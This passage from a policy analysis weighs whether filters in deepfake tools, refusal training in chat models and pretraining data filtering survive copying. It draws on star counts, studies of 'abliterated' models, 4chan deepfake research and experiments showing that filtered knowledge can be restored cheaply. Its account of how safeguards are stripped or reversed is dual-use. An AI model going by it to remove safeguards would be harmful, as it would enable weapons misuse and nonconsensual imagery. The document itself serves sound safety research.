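| Future-Roop, which continues roop-unleashed | Not stated | 78 | 25 | About August 2025 | Active in mid-2025 |
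| FaceFusion | Probably restricted | 24,001 | 3,766 | Late July 2025 | Still active at the end of 2025 |
| "Unlocked" fork of FaceFusion | Advertised as unlocked | 8 | 0 | Spring 2024 | Last changed around the end of 2023 |
| Deep-Live-Cam | "Uncensored" in May 2024; check advertised by July 2025 | 71,852 | 10,306 | Late July 2025 | September 2023 to at least November 2026 |
| ReActor for ComfyUI, original | No nudity detector | About 1,780 | Unknown | January 2025 | Disabled in January 2025 |
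| ReActor for ComfyUI, new version | Nudity detector | 551 | 103 | About late May 2025 | From early 2025 |
| ReActor for the browser interface, new version | Advertised as safe for work | 220 | 66 | About late May 2025 | From early 2025 |

Roop had about twelve times as many stars and forks as roop-unleashed. The counts are from different dates, but this hardly affects the comparison. Roop gained only about 300 stars between 10 May and late July 2025, so its total in January was probably a little over 29,000.

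But these totals overstate roop's popularity, because a star stays until the person who gave it removes it. Thousands of people may have starred roop when it first became famous in 2023 and never opened it again. Growth is a better guide to what newcomers were choosing. Roop-unleashed gained about 130 stars a month from May to December 2024. Roop, by then abandoned, gained about 120 a month in the middle of 2025. The unfiltered copy was therefore attracting newcomers about as fast as an original that nobody maintained, which is respectable but well short of taking over.

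Comparing roop-unleashed with FaceFusion is fairer, since both projects had active developers. In May 2024 FaceFusion had almost eleven times as many stars as roop-unleashed (15,377 against 1,418), and over the following year it gained more than 600 a month. If FaceFusion had a filter, as its "unlocked" fork suggests, most people replacing roop chose another filtered program.

Deep-Live-Cam's huge growth in 2024 can't count for either side, because the project was openly unfiltered when it had 150 stars and it's unclear when that changed. Its later growth is slightly more useful as evidence. It gained about 58,000 more stars between November 2024 and November 2026, after it had stopped calling itself uncensored. Some of the people who starred it in that period may have found that the filter was off, but the "uncensored" label evidently didn't attract them.

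The ReActor figures look worse for filters, since the new ComfyUI version had less than a third of the old one's stars. But when GitHub disables a repository, its replacement starts with no stars, and 551 in under five months is a decent start. We also can't tell how many of the original's users stayed with the old version, which would have kept working on their computers. There is no comparable figure for the unfiltered copy on the other site, which has fewer visitors and so would tend to produce fewer stars anyway.

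It is also unclear what happened to roop-unleashed. By about the end of 2025 it was missing from the list of deepfake projects in Ecosyste.ms' *Topic*, where its January total would have put it fifth. C0untFloyd may have withdrawn it, GitHub may have removed it, or Ecosyste.ms may have stopped tracking it. If GitHub removed it, its growth after the removal would reflect GitHub's decisions rather than users' preferences. Future-Roop, an admirer's attempt to continue it, had 78 stars by about August 2025.

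### What the counts leave out

GitHub stars do not measure how many people use a program. Anyone can download a program from GitHub without an account, and plenty of people star a project because they read about it in the news. Deep-Live-Cam also offers non-technical users a ready-made version on its own website, so they never need to visit GitHub. Fork counts do not measure use either, because forks are mostly personal copies.

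Stars probably also underestimate interest in the unfiltered projects, because a star normally appears on a person's public profile, next to any work they do under their own name. A programmer might be willing to star roop but not a project called nsfw-roop. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but it would have to be very large to explain a gap of twelve to one.

Misuse is even harder to see. Someone who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate doesn't need any of these programs, because commercial websites will make one from a photograph. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, though one person can account for many visits. Someone blocked by a filter may find it easiest to use one of these sites instead, and that wouldn't show up in any fork's star count. This weakens the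 case for filters in one respect, since the harm may still happen. It also weakens the argument about splitting the community, because a person who switches to a commercial site hasn't joined a rival project.

The projects differed in too many ways for us to isolate the effect of the filter. Roop came first and had the original name. Roop-unleashed had more features and two competitors with better publicity. Ideally, one project would release two versions that were identical except for the filter, give them equal prominence, and count how many people regularly used each. ReActor came closest to this, but GitHub's intervention moved the program and changed its filter at the same time.

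### Did users follow the unfiltered copies?

Judging by GitHub stars, most people did not move to the fork. Roop-unleashed ended with about a twelfth of roop's stars, even though it had a capable developer, roop's founder had stopped working on roop, and it had a head start of more than a year before Deep-Live-Cam suddenly became famous. This suggests that "everyone would start using the fork" is not a good general rule.

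A narrower prediction, that people who want to make pornography would move, could still be true. Suppose that 5% of the 30,000 people who starred roop wanted it for that purpose. Roop-unleashed has enough stars for all 1,500 of them to have switched, along with another thousand people who just liked its browser interface. In that case, the filter would have bothered very few of roop's users, but it would also have stopped almost nobody from making pornography. The star totals are also consistent with most of the 1,500 having tried roop, met the filter and given up.

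Roop's history therefore gives maintainers little reason to fear that they will lose their community if they add a filter, but it doesn't show how much misuse the filter would prevent.

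## How often projects and models are copied, and what the copies drop

Roop and its relatives are only a handful of programs, but researchers have counted copies across thousands of software forks and nearly two million AI models. These counts are easy to misread because they can refer to how many copies people make, how much people use those copies, or how much harm they do with them.

The number of copies is a poor guide to the number of users, and neither measures harm, which mostly determines whether a filter is worth having. One popular copy of a face-swap program might have 50,000 users, nearly all of them harmless. As with the unilateralist's curse, one man with one copy might do more damage by making hundreds of fake nude pictures for strangers who never install the program.

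### Hard forks of software

The two best-known studies of hard forks count copies made, and both are now old. In *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, Robles and González-Barahona (2012) used Wikipedia as a starting point to collect 220 notable forks, then recorded why each began and what became of both projects. Sixty forks began for technical reasons, usually because developers wanted something the original lacked. Another 44 began because the original had stopped and somebody wanted to keep it going. Only 16 began because of differences within the development team. Most often, both projects survived. Very few forks merged back into the original, so GCC's adoption of EGCS was unusual.

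Zhou and colleagues (2020) interviewed owners and searched GitHub, where they identified 15,306 hard forks by looking for signs of independence, such as a new name or a long run of changes that the original never adopted. Attitudes had softened since Raymond described forking as a last resort, and many owners now saw a hard fork as a friendly alternative to the original.

Maintainers cannot use either study to estimate how likely a split is, because both started from forks that had already happened. To estimate that risk, researchers would have to start from projects that had made an unpopular decision and count how many split. Wikipedia is also more likely to cover forks that became famous, which probably makes survival look more common than it is. Both studies would probably miss a copy of a face-swap program with only the filter removed, since it would be neither famous nor very different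 from the original. Newer figures, such as OpenClaw's 81,000 forks, are too broad instead, because they count everyone who pressed the fork button.

### Tracing a model's descent

Models are easier to trace than software forks because many uploaders say which model they started from. On Hugging Face, the largest public store of AI models, uploaders can tag a derivative model with its parent and the kind of change made. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these tags to join the records of 1.86 million models into family trees.

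One of these trees begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM that has 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 are compressed versions that run on weaker computers, and the other five were trained further. Only two of the 18 have descendants of their own, so the remaining 128 models all come from those two. In other trees, some lines of descent run to almost 40 generations.

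This is also a count of copies made, and it relies on uploaders to name the parent model honestly. They can leave it blank, and those with something to hide have a reason to. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use language models without safeguards, describes finding such models on a large scale as the biggest barrier to studying them.

Laufer and colleagues also compared the licences of parent and child models across 320,065 links. The licence changed in about 48,000 of them (15%). They then arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, and 84% of the changes ran in the same direction along that order. Broadly, models moved from commercial or use-restricted licences to permissive or copyleft ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids using the model to make pornography and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to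 include the same terms. When a derivative of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts use.

The 15% is a share of all 320,065 links, including those whose parents had no restriction to lose. There are many such parents, since Apache 2.0 and MIT together make up over 60% of the licences that uploaders report. If only half of the links began with a restricted parent, and every change came from that half, the rate of loss among them would be 30%.

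Documentation also tends to shrink when models are copied. Most models come with a model card, a page describing the model's purpose and often its risks. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and that about 30% of derivative models had cards whose wording showed that software had written them. They measured length rather than content, so we can't say how often a warning disappeared. But someone who downloads a derivative of a derivative may well see neither the original terms nor the original advice.

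### From models to applications

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from models to the programs that use them. They took 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python code that named them. Code can mention a model in a comment without using it, so they checked that each program ran the model. This left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models.

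They then compared each model's licence with the licence of the program using it. By their rules, 35.5% of 362,424 links broke the model's terms. In almost 85% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written specially for AI, which often restricts use, and the program had a permissive licence. Such restrictions hardly ever reached the program:

| Type of licence on the model | Share of links where the program's licence was of the same type |
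|---|---|
| Permissive, such as MIT | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Weaker forms of copyleft | 1.7% |
| Written for AI models, often restricting use | 0.4% |

Programmers kept copyleft terms much more often than use restrictions, perhaps because they have had decades to get used to copyleft. Even so, about three-quarters of the programs that used a copyleft model had some other kind of licence.

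The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules for what counts as a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied rules from the European Union to the same stage, the rate fell to 3.2%, and another research group's rules gave 1.1%. They argue that the older rules miss most conflicts because those rules were designed for ordinary software. They interpret AI licences as commonly requiring a program to include the model's original terms, even if the program's code has a different licence.

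That is a fair reading of the licences, but it may overstate what the programmers did. A program can use a model without containing it, by downloading it from Hugging Face, where the original licence is still displayed. A programmer who then puts an MIT licence on 200 lines of his own code hasn't obviously relicensed the model. Many programmers also seem to choose a permissive licence out of habit. Of the repositories that used a company's hosted model, which has its own terms of service, 81.5% also had permissive licences. Jewitt and colleagues calculate that choosing a different licence for the program would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts, which suggests that they come more from carelessness than defiance.

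The study counts how many programs use a model, but it doesn't cover how many people run those programs or whether any of them violate the model's licence.

These results are a reason to doubt licences as safeguards, but they are weak evidence about content filters. A programmer who has no objection to a project's use restrictions can still drop them by forgetting to include the licence terms when copying it. A filter in the project's code is copied along with everything else, so it normally disappears only when someone deliberately removes it.

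### Models altered to stop refusing

Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Some people deliberately remove this safeguard from open-weight models and publish the altered copies under labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated".

Sokhansanj based *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) on 8,608 repositories of models with altered safeguards. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models as abliterated, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to an NPR report, WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, reports that in July the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic. (Heretic is a tool for removing refusals.)

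These three counts use different definitions, so the lower figures for 2026 are not evidence of a decline. The NPR comparison is the most useful for judging growth because it follows one label over time, and it shows a tenfold increase in about two years. NPR attributes much of this to new tools that let people without expertise alter a model on an ordinary laptop. The number of people who could publish an altered copy has probably risen, as has the chance that each one does so, and both increases worsen the unilateralist's curse.

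All three are counts of copies made. They are large enough to show that someone will publish a version of a popular chat model without its refusals, but small compared with Hugging Face as a whole. The figure of 6,500 is about one for every 290 of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues recorded in 2025, and the site has grown since. The proportion among chat models must be higher, because many of the other models translate text or sort photographs and had no refusals to remove. The same altered model may also appear several times, in versions for different kinds of computer.

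Some models are also removed, which the totals don't show. Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed for cyberattacks, and in October 2026 the site took down a model that its maker had openly advertised for that purpose. Stokel-Walker found other models with similar advertising still on the site.

### Which copies people use

Downloads are the closest available measure of how much copies are used, and they are very uneven. Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of the people and groups publishing altered models received over 60% of the downloads. Most publishers therefore have a small audience, as most forks of roop did, and the count of 6,500 altered models overstates how many thriving rivals a maintainer faces.

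Derivative models are much more popular than the unfiltered copies of roop were. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 21% of downloads across Hugging Face went to fine-tuned models and another 16% to models given further general training. Models altered at least twice received 7%. Most of these changes presumably had nothing to do with safeguards, since people fine-tune models to handle a new language or a company's documents. But the figures show that users will readily choose a copy over an original if it does something they need.

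The same study found that licences with acceptable-use policies were gaining download share from unrestricted ones. Users evidently aren't avoiding models with rules, but this is weak evidence about filters, as it was with BLOOM's licence.

Demand for filters themselves is also large. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data was a detector of sexually explicit images, which people probably use mainly to moderate websites. A maintainer who wants a nudity filter can therefore start with a free, widely used component.

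Downloads are still an imperfect measure of use. An automated system may download the same model thousands of times, while one person may download it once and share it with a hundred friends. WYSU points out that people can run these models on their own computers without an internet connection, so the developers can't see what anyone asks. Some users never download anything. Gizmodo's *While AI industry frets over safeguards one company is building a model* describes a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration, which has launched a product based on the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 without many of the model's usual safeguards. If a company runs one altered copy for thousands of customers, it still counts as only one copy.

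### Harm on an anonymous forum

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) began by collecting posts from one board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, over 41 days from late January to early March 2026. They identified 24,105 sexual images and videos of real people made with AI without their consent. About a third were videos.

Automated detectors found the images. The researchers checked a random sample of 200 videos, found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual material, and included all 8,203 videos in the total. The total is therefore an estimate, though probably a good one for that board in those weeks. It doesn't cover private groups or websites that charge to make such pictures.

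A commercial detector attributed most of the fully generated images and most of the videos to open-weight models. It attributed about 42% of those images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15% to Flux, both open-weight image generators, and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model. These figures are the detector's best guesses, and they exclude 2,363 photographs in which someone had altered only the clothing, because the detector is unreliable on those.

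Cui and colleagues blame the lack of effective safeguards in these models. Stable Diffusion often had few safeguards to remove, since it can produce sexual images from simple requests. Wan's developers reported filtering inappropriate material out of its training data, but other people undid this safeguard by training derivative models to produce sexual videos.

The board's users also shared links to 4,216 altered models that were still available. Publishers described 1,451 of these as sexual, and about 60% of those imitated a particular person. Nearly all of the sexual models were on a single archive site, and 63% of the models there had at some point disappeared from the site that first hosted them. Evidently, people who knew where to look could still get a model after it was deleted from its original site.

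The study shows which tools people used, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the abuse would have happened if Wan and Stable Diffusion had been harder to misuse. Some people would have turned to hosted services. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examined 282,154 posts made on another 4chan board between June and November 2025. Grok, xAI's hosted model, accounted for 12.9% of the posts' references to models, and Stable Diffusion for 11.7%. These figures measure mentions of tools rather than pictures made with them, but they suggest that people who want such pictures don't rely only on open-weight models.

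### A few producers and many requests

Cui and colleagues' data also help to explain how a few copies can do a lot of harm. Many people on the board post a photograph and ask somebody else to make the fake. The researchers found 61 users with recognisable names who had each posted at least five items. Together they posted about a fifth of the total, and one of them posted 780. Most of the other posts were anonymous, so production may be even more concentrated.

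This weakens the case for a filter that stops only unskilled users. Someone who can't remove the filter can ask a producer who can, and that producer needs only one unfiltered copy to serve hundreds of requests. Seventeen of the 61 producers also gave practical advice on the board, which helps others become producers.

However, most people who asked got nothing. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests and found a matching picture or video for only 22.6%. The true figure is probably higher, since their automatic face matching will have missed some. Medeiros and colleagues, using a different method on the other board, found answers to just 62 of 17,702 requests for images. Some of the rest may have paid a website or learned to do it themselves. But these numbers fit the view of the one deepfake developer who thought a filter would work, because most people didn't get what they wanted even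 with skilled strangers on the same forum.

Earlier research on sexual deepfakes found that nearly all the targets were celebrities, but on this board 55.8% of the items showed people who were not celebrities, as did about three-quarters of the requests. The classifier that separated the two groups was right on 88% of a test set, so the exact split is uncertain, but its errors are too few to explain the difference from earlier findings. One reason for the change is that current tools, like roop, need only one photograph.

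Civitai took down models of real people in May 2025. Medeiros and colleagues found that references on 4chan to tools and other resources rose in July and August, and they suggest that people may have moved there from Civitai. This is possible, but their data begin in June, so they can't compare 4chan before and after the removal. The rise also came two months late and didn't last.

### Deaths linked to AI

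The most serious harms are the hardest to connect to copies. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, reports that Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which someone used AI to help with a real plot or attack. These cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths.

This is a count of harm done, but it doesn't separate altered models from ordinary chatbots with their safeguards intact, and the attackers might have gone ahead without AI. The figure is a good reason to take misuse seriously, but we can't use it to estimate how many people have died because someone published a copy without a safeguard.

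## Experiments on safeguards built into the model itself

Removing the filter from a face-swap program, or the trained refusals from a chat model, unlocks an ability that was already there. Filtering the training data avoids this weakness because the model never gains the ability. Every copy of the weights then lacks it, and nobody can add it by editing code.

Teaching a model the missing knowledge takes suitable data, skill and computing power. But one person can do this and publish the result for everyone, so a built-in safeguard works only if the effort required deters the few people who might otherwise do it.

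### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this idea. The researchers, mostly from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch. All had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and each learned from 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed in how much text related to biological weapons the researchers left in the training data.

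To find this text, the researchers made a list of specialist terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strict filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A milder version used a small model in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

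The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many of the original questions were easy to guess, and choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance in one version of the test. The researchers saw no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

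For comparison, the researchers added safeguards to the unfiltered model after training. The main one was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It worked about as well as filtering until they trained the models further to try to teach them the missing subject, using up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with safeguards added afterwards.

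When the models were trained further on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models showed no more knowledge of the dangerous subject than before. This result matters for derivative models because most people who make them have ordinary purposes and are unlikely to teach a model weapons biology by accident.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if a person or a search tool gave them a document containing it. Filtering also does little about tendencies such as rudeness. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model learns precise facts from a small number of documents, which developers can remove, but can pick up a tendency from almost anything. Casper and colleagues add that filtering out a narrow scientific topic doesn't seem durable either.

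Ten thousand steps is also not many. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get. The data and tests they used had cost another team more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think a real attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and consult experts.

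### How hard it is to restore the knowledge

Several teams tested these results further in 2026. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data. Their largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

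Those figures measure how little medicine the models learned. The results were less impressive when the researchers tested how hard it was to teach the models medicine afterwards. Restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after word-level filtering as after unlearning, which suppresses knowledge once training is over. When the researchers had removed whole documents, as in *Deep Ignorance*, it took only 1.5 times as much.

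Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject it has never seen. The models trained with medical words removed learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model. But the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so a careless filter could also annoy ordinary users.

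In November, Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) tried to strengthen filtering by using some of the removed documents. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. In their largest model, of about one billion parameters, restoring the lost ability took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest.

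The absolute numbers are less encouraging. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and two million is about twenty novels. These were small models, and even the unfiltered ones probably had little medical knowledge, so there wasn't much to restore. Still, a method that takes twenty times as much data to undo as filtering can remain practical to undo.

The strongest evidence against relying on filtering comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The team left viral proteins out of the training data. As they increased model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, a filtered model improved almost as much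 as an unfiltered one at predicting the effects of mutations in other proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins. The filter was therefore selective, and it was more effective in larger models.

It was also cheap to reverse, as further training restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Both estimates leave out the cost of finding data. This omission matters little for viral proteins, whose sequences are mostly public, but it could matter a great deal for detailed knowledge of weapons.

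Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that the filtered model's advantage in durability could disappear or even reverse, and they proved that missing information doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning. It is therefore unwise to treat the original result as a guarantee. However, their training runs lasted 293 steps, far fewer than the original 10,000, so the retest doesn't settle how long a full recovery would take.

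These experiments support filtering training data as a way to keep a model ignorant of a subject, but how long that lasts depends heavily on the subject. If the missing material is public, computing power is cheap enough that one motivated person could restore the knowledge and publish the resulting model. Filtering should stop many more people when the material is rare and takes expertise to collect, at least until someone publishes a suitable dataset.

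### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has tried a similar safeguard on a far larger model. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot found that the model became better at hacking as its training increased, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises, and removed both before the open release while keeping the ordinary programming tasks.

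Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
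| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The safeguard lowered K3.1 Pro's success rate by 9.5 percentage points, the difference between its two versions. This doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version without the cuts had gained about 57 points over K3, and the safeguard prevented only a sixth of that gain, so someone who downloads the released model still gets a much better hacking tool than K3.

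Two things help explain why the effect was small. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so removing material from the later training couldn't erase what K3 had already learned. Hacking also shares many skills with ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to improve. A developer can remove medicine from the training data and still get a model that is good at physics, but it is much harder to train a model that excels at programming and can't find faults in software.

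Moonshot's stated aim was also modest. Maier reports that the company didn't want open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, which is a reasonable goal. But on Moonshot's own test, the cuts took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it, so a criminal who finds K3.1 Pro inadequate can download DeepSeek's model instead.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Users can reject a built-in safeguard without retraining anything, by keeping an older version of the model. They had this option in November 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on images filtered for sexual content. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the company had to prevent either pictures of children or pornographic ones, according to Fortune (2022). A model that can make both could presumably produce sexual images of children.

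Many users were angry, and Artnet News describes complaints on Reddit and Discord that Stability AI had betrayed the spirit of open source. "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?" one user asked. According to The Decoder, Mostaque replied that people could fine-tune the model on adult content themselves. He was probably right, because nude images are much easier to collect than data about biological weapons. The safeguard was therefore unlikely to stop a determined user for long.

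On 7 December 2022, Stability AI released version 2.1 with "less restrictive dataset filtering", according to its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), a comparison of Stable Diffusion versions, lists a filtered dataset for 2.1's main training and a less strictly filtered one for its fine-tuning. The company may have been responding to complaints about censorship, or may have decided that the original filter removed too many harmless pictures.

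Meanwhile version 1.5 remained very popular:

- In 2024 people downloaded it more than 6 million times in one month, making it the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.
- *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) gives a figure of more than 3 million downloads a month.
- *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that it was the most common base for a popular type of add-on model on Civitai.

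These figures are good evidence that a large community can keep using an older model for years, but weaker evidence of why it does. Without matching counts for 2.0 and 2.1, we can't tell what share of users rejected the newer versions. Version 2.0 also made it harder to imitate particular artists or depict celebrities, and Fortune reports that those changes came from how the model processed text, not from the removal of adult images. Some users must have stayed with 1.5 because of these changes, or because their favourite add-ons were made for it.

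There is better evidence about people who wanted sexual images. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, the Stanford researcher David Thiel links dissatisfaction with the filtered versions to the continued use of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which he calls "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery". Thiel also found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset that supplied some of Stable Diffusion's training images. Stability AI therefore had a reason to filter its data whatever users thought of the results.

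Stable Diffusion supports the deepfake leader's prediction better than roop does, since many people kept using a less restricted version, without even needing a fork. But switching to Stable Diffusion 2.0 meant giving up several things users liked in return for improvements that many of them didn't value. By contrast, the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro is so much more capable than K3 that hardly anyone would go back to K3 to avoid the safeguard, even for hacking. Users are most likely to accept a built-in safeguard if it comes in the first public version or together with a large improvement.

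### Whoever pays for training decides

Only people with the computing power to train a model can choose what it learns from, so a volunteer who can merge a content filter can't add this kind of safeguard himself. For *Deep Ignorance*, filtering the training data took a day and a half on 80 high-end AI chips, and that was a tiny part of the total computing. Volunteers can still suppress knowledge in a finished model, but in these experiments such safeguards were usually easier to undo than data filtering.

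This makes removing the safeguard far cheaper than adding it. An outsider may be able to restore the missing knowledge for less than $100 but can't afford to train a large model from scratch without it. The more durable safeguard is therefore available only to companies, governments and groups with generous sponsors. EleutherAI, for example, developed its filters on chips donated by the cloud company CoreWeave.

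Centralised control also has dangers. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that developers can use the same filtering methods to suppress any information they dislike. Filtering a public dataset also affects models that other developers train on it, and those developers may not know that something is missing. A small project could benefit from training on a carefully filtered public dataset instead of building its own filter, but it would also inherit the political choices of whoever made the dataset.

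Users will find such choices hard to detect, because a gap in a model's knowledge may look like a weak model. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but none said precisely what they removed or how they checked the results.

Filtering can also take knowledge away from people with good uses for it, such as doctors and vaccine researchers. Maiwald and colleagues describe an alternative in which developers confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. They can then produce one version with that knowledge and one without, and offer the full version only to trusted users. This would help legitimate researchers, but it would give developers even more power, because they would decide whom to trust and would have to keep the full weights private.

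Developers can share some of this power by publishing their filters. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code along with their models, but withheld the documents they had removed. Contributors to an open project could debate the list of blocked terms and propose changes in pull requests, as they do with code, but the changes would take effect only when somebody paid for another training run.

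## What licences, hosting sites and laws can impose on every copy

Few volunteer projects can afford to train a model on data without harmful material, and anyone can delete a filter from a project's code. But someone who publishes a fork still has to obey the original's licence, the hosting site's rules and the law, even if every user leaves the original project.

### Use-restricted licences

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) restrict how people may use models, code and data. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that identifies bacterial diseases, whose licence might forbid doctors to diagnose a patient with the model alone. Ethical Source licences place similar restrictions on ordinary software.

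RAIL licences such as BLOOM's typically require anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include the same restrictions. Like copyleft licences, they rely on copyright to apply their terms to every copy. This legal basis is less certain for models than for code, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights.

Normally only the copyright holder can enforce a model's licence. A woman who appears in a fake nude picture can't sue its maker for breaking the licence, though other laws may protect her. A volunteer maintainer could sue, but would first have to learn about the misuse, identify an anonymous user and pay a lawyer.

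Public examples of enforcement are rare. A co-founder of Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the Chinese president singing. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, the co-founder said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of separate software that the model relied on. Hugging Face still hosted similar models of Joe Biden. The restriction had an effect because the hosting site chose to enforce it, without anyone going to court.

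The Open Source Initiative does not count use-restricted licences as open source. Two of its ten criteria forbid discrimination against people or groups and against "fields of endeavor", so a licence that bans sexual deepfakes fails. The rule lets a programmer combine code from hundreds of projects without checking whether every author approves of the use. But a maintainer whose licence forbids a harmful use cannot call the project open source under this definition.

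### Licences that the author can change later

Open-source licences also prevent developers from withdrawing permission to use what they have released. In April 2024 Microsoft published a language model, WizardLM 2, under the permissive Apache licence, then deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded it and were sharing it, and the licence allowed them to continue.

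Gagnon and colleagues propose "Modifiable" licences, which would let licensors require everyone to move to a newer version, accept new restrictions, or stop using the work. Licensors would have to act in good faith, and only to fix a fault, avoid legal liability or prevent harm to society. They would also have to treat all users alike, so they couldn't cut off a competitor or start charging royalties. Users would have a reasonable time to comply and would have to pass the licensor's notice on to anyone who got the work from them.

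In one of their examples, a developer publishes a model that analyses how people move, to help prevent accidents at work. If he found others using it for mass surveillance, he could ban that use for everybody and give them 30 days to stop.

A licence that let the developer withdraw permission from users who had done nothing wrong would not meet the Free Software Foundation's definition of free software. The Open Source Initiative's definition does not mention irrevocability, but any new ban on a particular use would probably break its rule against restricting fields of endeavour.

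The proposal also has practical problems. Git, the system most projects use to store code, gives each user a complete copy that never contacts the original, so there is no "kill switch". Gagnon and colleagues suggest making users sign up for a newsletter about licence changes, but concede that this might look like gatekeeping. They also accept that some companies would avoid software they might later have to remove, but reply that companies increasingly design their systems to work with several language models. That is a better answer for a company running a simple chatbot than for one that has spent months fine-tuning and testing a particular model.

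Gagnon and colleagues want companies, rather than individual employees, to hold these powers, but a volunteer project with 300 copyright holders has no obvious equivalent of a company. Their draft for the Apache licence lets a licensor withdraw "their Contribution", so one contributor might be able to make everyone remove his code. This would be the blocking form of the unilateralist's curse. Contributors could prevent it by signing their rights over to a foundation.

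### What GitHub forbids

Hosting sites can enforce their rules much more easily than copyright holders can, because they can remove a copy themselves. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* forbids projects that are designed for, or encourage, using AI to make sexual pictures of people without their consent, sexual material involving minors, or violent extremist propaganda. Moderators consider how a project works, how its developers advertise it, which sites it links to and what help its maintainers give.

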